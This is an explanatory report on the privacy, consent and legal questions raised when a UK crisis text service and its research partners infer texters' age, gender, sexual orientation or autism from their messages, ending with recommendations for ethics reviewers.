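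When human readers can recognise the right answer, they can check a sample. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) uses the machine's labels to decide which texts people should check, and its statistical guarantees hold even if people stop checking early. This method suits attributes that readers can see in a text, such as misinformation. A reader of Shout's conversations could confirm that a texter had mentioned being autistic, but not whether a texter who never mentioned it had a diagnosis.

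Only texters can supply that answer, and many must do so to estimate the size of a rare group. Forman calculated that estimating a share of about 40% to within 10 percentage points takes 100 correctly labelled cases, while estimating a share of 4% to within one point takes 1,500. For Shout, these labels would have to come from texters picked at random, and nearly all of those picked would have to reply.

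## Privacy, consent and the law when people in crisis are profiled

People text Shout to get help, and most never answer a question about who they are. Predicting their answers from their messages uses those messages for a second purpose. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on what texters knew when they sent the messages.

### What Shout told its texters

Texters received an automatic reply before reaching a volunteer. Cahn reports that it included information about the privacy policy, while Liu and colleagues report that it included the terms and conditions. In a public explanation of how it uses data, Shout (2022) added that the reply links to both documents and that anyone who uses the service agrees to them, so texters agreed by continuing the conversation.

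Texters' consent was Shout's only legal basis for using their personal information until 6 November 2023, according to the charity's current privacy notice (Shout, 2026). The charity still relies on consent for people who texted before then, including everyone in the two studies.

Some texters may have read a promise on Shout's website that was more reassuring than the policy. The New Daily's *Royals’ mental health helpline exposed user conversations* (2022), which draws on Guardian reporting, quotes the site as saying in March 2020 that "individual conversations cannot and will not ever be shared". The studies' data run to 3 April 2020, so the promise was online for at least part of the period they cover. By late 2021 the charity had replaced it with a statement that Shout sometimes shared anonymised data with selected academic partners. The promise may have meant only that nobody would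 share conversations in identifiable form, but a texter who read it had no reason to expect that university researchers would receive the text of their conversation.

Imperial College's research ethics committee approved the work of Liu and colleagues (reference 19IC5511). The researchers write in their paper that national law and the institution's rules did not require written consent from participants' legal guardians or next of kin. They do not describe asking texters themselves whether they wanted to take part in research.

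The charity relied on consent as its legal basis for handling identifiable messages. This was separate from consent to research. The ethics committee allowed researchers to study copies with identifying details removed without asking each texter. Its approval is evidence that independent people reviewed the study, but not that texters had agreed to it.

The arrangement became controversial in February 2022, when The Observer published allegations about the charity's use of data for research. The New Daily reported that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, was assessing the matter. Within days Shout published its explanation, saying that it removes details such as city names, workplaces and social media handles from conversations. Shout concluded that researchers "cannot access complete conversations".

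That is hard to reconcile with the paper by Liu and colleagues, who describe classifying "full conversations". The charity may have meant that a conversation without its identifying details is no longer complete, but most readers would take the sentence to mean that researchers see only extracts.

Mental Health Innovations' *Trustees’ Annual Report and Financial Statements* (2022) states that the ICO finished its investigation in March 2023 and found the allegations "entirely unfounded". This is the charity's own summary, and the regulator's reasons would matter, because a finding that the charity had anonymised the data lawfully would not establish that texters understood what would happen to their messages. The trustees also report that the article harmed the charity's reputation and led to lost income and substantial legal fees, so a dispute about research can damage the service.

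The same report announced a new legal basis, which the charity expected to be clearer for users. Since November 2023 Shout has relied on its "legitimate interests" in running and improving the service and, for sensitive information, on a "substantial public interest" in confidential support. The current notice is much more open about research than the old promise. It says that the charity analyses anonymised conversations, shares some with academic partners, and has used them to teach an AI to play a texter in volunteers' training. It does not mention predicting anyone's age, gender or sexual orientation.

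### Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai

The American case became public a few weeks before the British one. In January 2022 Politico reported that Crisis Text Line was sharing data from its conversations with Loris.ai, a company whose software helps customer service staff sound more empathetic. Crisis Text Line owned shares in Loris.ai, and the two had once had the same chief executive, according to a report carried by thevergetoday.pages.dev. People who contacted the line had consented to data collection before the chat began and could read about the sharing. A critic quoted in the report argued that neither removing personal details nor adding a clause to the terms of service could make the sharing ethical. Crisis Text Line ended the arrangement within days.

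Shout shared data for a more defensible purpose. The data went to a university that was studying the service and its users, and Liu and colleagues declare no commercial relationships, although the charity helped fund the research through a donation to Imperial. But the two services obtained consent in much the same way, by pointing people to a policy at the start of a conversation. Someone might be willing to help researchers understand self-harm but object to training customer service software, and a single set of terms doesn't let them accept one use and refuse the other.

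### Whether a texter in distress can agree

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the UK kept in its own version after leaving the EU, consent must be freely given, specific and informed, and people must give it through a clear action. For special category data, which include data about health and sexual orientation, consent must also be explicit.

Shout's old arrangement fell short on several of these points. Texters could refuse only by giving up the service, which left someone thinking about suicide with little real choice. Civil Society's *ICO orders Penny Appeal to stop sending unsolicited texts* reports the regulator's advice that consent cannot be a condition of subscribing to a service. That advice concerned charities' marketing messages, but the requirement that consent be freely given applies generally.

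Few texters can have been well informed either. The current notice is more than 2,000 words long and would take over eight minutes to read at an ordinary speed, while Cahn reports that Shout aimed to connect people with a volunteer in under five minutes.

UK law generally lets children consent to online services from the age of 13, but it exempts counselling services, so a younger child can text Shout without a parent's permission. This is sensible, because the child may be afraid of a parent. But a 12-year-old who is allowed to text Shout may still not understand what a university might do with the conversation.

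People in distress can still make decisions about their data. They could answer a short, plain question, especially after the conversation, when many are calmer. The charity could ask whether researchers may study their messages with names removed, and accept a one-word refusal.

Dropping consent as the legal basis was arguably more honest, because the charity no longer presents a condition of the service as a free choice. But it leaves texters with less say. They can object in writing, or text the word LOOFAH to have their personal information deleted. However, Shout keeps anonymised data indefinitely, so deletion may come too late to keep a conversation out of research. The notice also describes no simple way for texters to opt out of research while keeping a record that could help staff next time.

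The texter survey is different because the charity still relies on consent for it. Someone who never opened the survey may have fallen asleep, but someone who gave their age and gender and left out their sexual orientation has come much closer to refusing. Inferring that person's orientation from the conversation would obtain the same information without the consent the survey requires.

An estimate for all texters as a group is less intrusive, since nobody needs to know what the software predicted for any one person. It still uses the conversation to infer an answer that the texter may have withheld on purpose. Adding "prefer not to say" to each question would help separate refusals from other missing answers, and researchers could then leave those who refused out of any prediction.

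### What can go wrong

A correct guess can do harm if the wrong person learns of it. A volunteer who saw that a texter was probably gay might recommend an LGBTQ+ charity, and the message would stay on a phone that a parent might check. Shout's notice suggests that texters might want to delete their conversations.

The label could also reach people outside the service. Mental Health Innovations counts more than 28,000 conversations between May 2018 and June 2023, about 1.4% of the total, in which a clinician began an "active rescue", calling the police because somebody was at imminent risk of suicide. If a texter's record included an inferred orientation, staff could pass it on with the details the police needed.

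A correct guess about a child's age may bring help that the child does not want. A 13-year-old who pretends to be older may be trying to avoid a call to social services. Sometimes staff should make the call anyway, because the child is in danger. But children who expect a call may stop texting, and Shout could not then help them.

LaForge, Teo and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences and Perceptions of Crisis Text Services*, interviewed 39 young adults in Oregon who had had suicidal thoughts, 26 of whom had used a crisis text service. Many valued the anonymity. One felt more comfortable because the counsellor could not contact anyone they knew. Another, who had never texted a crisis line, feared that the conversation would go on some kind of record, and a third worried that a future employer might find out. The researchers also found hints that some texters limit what they disclose about suicidal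 thoughts to avoid the police or an ambulance.

The interviews were about crisis services in general, and the participants were not a representative sample, so the interviews cannot show how many people would be put off by demographic inference. But 33 of the 39 participants belonged to a sexual minority. Sexual minorities have particular reason to fear losing their anonymity, and they make up a large share of the texters who answer Shout's survey.

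Wrong guesses cause different problems. A trans boy who has told nobody else might receive a message addressed to a young woman. A volunteer might suggest that a child see their GP alone, or ask an adult of 25 about school. Nearly half of the "not heterosexual" labels from Cahn's model were wrong, so if volunteers saw the labels, mistakes of this kind would be routine.

A label could also make volunteers less attentive. If the software marked a texter as an adult, a volunteer might read a remark about homework and not ask the texter's age.

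Groups can suffer even when nobody labels an individual. Suppose the charity accepted Liu and colleagues' very low count of autistic texters and dropped a plan to train volunteers to support them. If the model had missed many autistic texters, the whole group would be worse off. Data protection law would offer little help, because it protects identifiable people and not groups as such.

### The case for inferring anyway

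The strongest reason to infer demographics is that not knowing them also does harm. Cesare and colleagues acknowledge that predicting users' traits raises questions about privacy and data ownership, but argue that researchers who know who is in their data can correct for over-represented groups and so avoid worsening existing inequalities. A charity that relies on its survey may overlook people who are too ill, hurried or wary to answer it.

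Mental Health Innovations could use better figures to judge its outreach. Its report for 2022 sets out plans to reach underserved groups through community marketing and partner charities. If the organisation ran a campaign aimed at middle-aged men and most of them ignored the survey, it could not easily tell whether the campaign had worked.

The benefits may extend beyond Shout. According to the UK Statistics Authority's *Voluntary Application*, the charity has used nearly three million anonymised conversations to fill gaps in mental health data across regions and demographic groups. Its findings reach NHS leaders and government departments. People who never see a doctor are missing from most health records, so a text line may be one of the few sources of data on their needs.

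Safeguarding is a more urgent reason to profile texters. A volunteer who does not realise that a texter is 12 may miss signs of abuse or suggest steps that a child cannot take. The charity's experts chose autism and non-binary gender as the traits to predict in Liu and colleagues' study because autistic and non-binary people are at higher risk of mental health problems and may need tailored support. Liu and colleagues suggest that such predictions could also help services decide whom to answer first.

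The loss of privacy can be small in comparison. A model can process scrubbed text on a secure server and output only a percentage. Nobody has to read a conversation, and no texter is treated differently. Shout's software already analyses people's first messages to find those at greatest risk. This is arguably more intrusive, but few people would want to stop it.

This is a good argument for some projects, but no single project can rely on all of it. Safeguarding requires somebody to act on a prediction about a particular child, which means treating that texter differently from others. Researchers who defend their work as purely statistical therefore cannot also claim that it might protect children.

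The argument is also stronger for some attributes than for others. A reasonably accurate estimate of how many texters are under 18 could change how a charity trains its volunteers. Inferring sexual orientation carries the greatest risk of harm, and Cahn's model predicted it only slightly better than simple guessing. In *Academic partnerships*, Mental Health Innovations tells potential collaborators that early results can accurately identify texters' age and gender. That claim is fair for age, but Cahn's gender model was no more accurate than answering "not male" every time.

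### Asking at the start

A charity could also ask more people about their identity instead of inferring it. The Trevor Project, which supports young LGBTQ+ people in the United States, does this in its online chat service, TrevorChat. VentureBeat describes the form that people complete before they reach a counsellor. They can write a few words about how they feel, and they choose from five levels of distress. They must answer two questions about suicide, but questions about sexual orientation, gender identity and ethnicity are optional.

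The charity uses a language model to estimate suicide risk from these answers, so that the people most at risk get help first. It also checks whether its models work equally well for people of different orientations, gender identities and ethnicities. This check needs reliable demographic data, but not software that guesses anyone's identity.

Asking people their gender, sexual orientation and age lets them see what the charity wants to know, decline to answer, or describe themselves in a way that no classifier would have produced. Their answers are also more likely to be right than a classifier's output.

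Asking people directly is not a complete solution, because they may lie or skip the optional questions, and each question delays someone who needs help. The Trevor Project does not ask for orientation, gender or ethnicity in its text message service, TrevorText. People who contact an LGBTQ+ charity may also expect questions that would alarm someone texting a general service like Shout.

But a higher response rate is very valuable. The table shows what a charity could conclude if 80% of those who answered were women and it assumed nothing about those who didn't.

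| Share of texters who answer | Possible share of women among all texters |
|---|---|
| 10% | 8% to 98% |
| 50% | 40% to 90% |
| 80% | 64% to 84% |
| 95% | 76% to 81% |

The charity could pick a few texters in every hundred at random, ask each of them one optional question, and concentrate on getting replies. Other texters would face no extra delay.

### When scrubbed text is still personal data

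The GDPR covers information about a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly, but not anonymous information. Whether information is anonymous depends on the means someone is reasonably likely to use to identify the person, taking into account cost, time and available technology. The ICO suggests imagining a "motivated intruder", a determined and reasonably competent person who has no specialist skills but can search public sources.

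Removing names does not always meet this standard. If a charity replaces names with codes and keeps the key, the data are pseudonymised, and for the charity they are still personal data. Shout keeps texters' phone numbers and original messages for up to seven years after their last contact. Until it deletes them, someone with access to both the original and the scrubbed conversations could match them by comparing the words. Cahn also connected conversations from the same phone number, so the research data must have included some way of linking them, and several conversations together reveal more about a person than one does.

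A university that receives only the scrubbed copy is in a different position. The EU's Court of Justice decided a similar case, *EDPS v SRB*, in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board, which deals with failing banks, had invited shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular to comment on how it had handled the bank's collapse. It then passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, with each name replaced by a code.

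The Court held that a personal opinion is information about the person who expresses it. It also held that pseudonymised comments are personal data for a recipient only if that recipient could reasonably identify who wrote them. But the Board's duty to tell commenters who would receive their data depended on whether the Board itself could identify them when it collected the comments, which it could.

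By the same reasoning, Shout's conversations might be anonymous for researchers at Imperial, but the charity might still have had to tell texters that a university could receive them. British courts may take the ruling into account but are not bound by it, because the UK had already left the EU.

A British judgment supports a similar conclusion about security. Bevan Brittan's *Data Matters April 2026* (2026) describes a cyber attack on the retailer DSG, in which attackers took details of more than 5.6 million payment cards but not information that identified the cardholders. DSG argued that its security duties did not apply because the data were not personal, but the Court of Appeal sided with the ICO. A charity would therefore be unwise to protect scrubbed conversations less carefully because a thief could not name the people in them.

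In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR's definition of personal data. Information would not be personal for an organisation that cannot reasonably identify the person, even if another organisation can. Supporters say this puts the Court's approach into legislation. The EU's data protection authorities objected that it goes further than the Court did and would weaken people's protection. The European Parliament and the member states must agree to the change, so its status is worth checking before starting a European project. The change would not alter UK law.

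### What language models do to anonymity

The legal test takes available technology into account, so text that was anonymous in 2020 may not be anonymous now. Language models can search the web, combine small details and compare them with many candidates at little cost. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) matched pseudonymous online accounts to the people behind them. In their best result, they found 68% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches they proposed were correct. Older methods found almost none at that level of precision.

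Interviews stripped of identifying details are a closer parallel to Shout's data. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published such interviews with professionals about their use of AI. The researcher Tianshi Li soon linked six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific published work, and in some cases to a single author.

Most texters would be harder to identify than scientists, who talk about research that is on the web under their names. Thousands of teenagers panic about exams, and no public document would show which of them sent the messages. But a texter who describes an unusual accident or a court case may be easy to trace through the news. Someone who already knows the texter needs no technology. A former partner might recognise a conversation from an argument it describes, a pet's name and the date.

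Keeping the data on a secure server, as Liu and colleagues did, protects people by limiting who can access it, but this does not help if a copy leaks. The models also need protection, because language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training text. A charity that released a model trained on conversations could expose parts of those conversations.

### The law on inferred characteristics

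If researchers can reasonably identify the texters, the next legal question is whether a guess about someone's sexual orientation is special category data. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this category broadly in August 2022, in case C-184/20. Lithuanian law required certain people to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online, including the names of their partners. Readers could work out a person's sexual orientation from the partner's name, and the Court held that this was enough for the stricter rules on special category data to apply.

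A classifier can make thousands of unreliable inferences about sexual orientation from mentions of husbands and girlfriends, and the rules on special category data still apply to them. In a case about Meta in July 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the protection applies whether or not the information revealed is correct. The ICO's guidance similarly treats an organisation that sets out to infer such a characteristic as processing special category data, however uncertain the inference.

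A charity would then need one of the specific legal justifications for using such data. For its conversations, Shout cites the one that allows data to be used without consent when this is necessary to provide confidential counselling, advice or support. Predicting sexual orientation for a research paper does not seem necessary for that. The legality of the profiling therefore depends heavily on whether the scrubbed text is really anonymous or, if it is not, on the separate rules for research.

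The UK revised its research rules in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data protection provisions took effect in February 2026. The Act confirms that scientific research can be commercial as well as academic. It also allows people to consent to an area of research before its exact purposes are known. The consent must follow recognised ethical standards, and people must be able, as far as possible, to agree to only part of the research.

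The definition of statistical purposes matters most for projects like Shout's. Under it, the results must be aggregate, non-personal data, and the organisation must not use them, or the personal data behind them, to support decisions about a particular person. The safeguards for research rule out processing that is likely to cause someone substantial damage or distress, and generally forbid processing to make decisions about individuals, except in approved medical research. Under these rules, a charity could estimate how many texters are children, but it would need another legal justification before showing a volunteer that one texter is probably 13.

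Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited systems that use biometric data to sort individuals by sexual orientation, race, religion and some other characteristics. This ban does not cover software that guesses orientation from the content of text messages, which would instead fall under data protection law. Biometric data come from a person's physical or behavioural traits, such as their face, voice or gait, so the ban could apply to software that guessed orientation from a photograph. The European Commission's guidelines on the Act's prohibitions treat typing rhythm as biometric when software uses it to infer emotion, but not the content of what someone writes. The Act also does not govern a British charity's work for people in Britain.

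### What a reviewer should require

An ethics committee, funder or journal that receives a proposal of this kind should first ask for a purpose specific enough to test. "Understanding our users" would justify almost any analysis. From "Estimating the share of conversations with under-18s, to decide how many volunteers need extra training", reviewers can work out which attribute the researchers need and how accurate the estimate must be. That purpose would not justify predicting sexual orientation merely because the survey includes it. The researchers should also explain why asking a random sample would not work. *MHI's data and AI ethics principles* (2025) supports this approach by committing the charity, Mental Health Innovations, to a clear purpose for every analysis, to collecting only necessary data and to using the simplest method that is accurate enough.

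The researchers should publish only aggregate totals, with realistic margins of error, and leave out groups so small that a reader might recognise someone. They should keep the trained models and linked conversations on the secure server.

A reviewer should also require researchers to publish, for each attribute, the base rate in the test data, the majority baseline (the accuracy of always guessing the most common group), and the number of right and wrong predictions for each group. Neither Shout study reports all of these for its demographic predictions. Researchers should test the model on people whose conversations were not used in training, and check whether errors are more common in some groups. If the model does not beat the baseline by enough to serve the stated purpose, the project has no benefit to weigh against the intrusion.

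Texters need to be able to opt out by text message without affecting the help they get. The opt-out has to take effect before the charity anonymises the conversation, because it may be impossible to find that conversation afterwards. The notice should mention demographic prediction in words a 13-year-old would understand. The charity has a group of former texters and other service users who could check the wording. According to Mental Health Innovations' *The power of service user voices to shape research*, the group has already helped shape a research report with Imperial.

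The software's predictions should not be used to label individual texters. The software has to make a prediction for each conversation to produce a total, but the researchers can delete these predictions afterwards, and none should enter a texter's record or appear on a volunteer's screen. If a charity wants to identify children during conversations, it should propose that separately. The proposal should include evidence from live use and a legal basis for acting on individuals, and it should require a volunteer to ask the texter's age before anyone relies on the software's guess.
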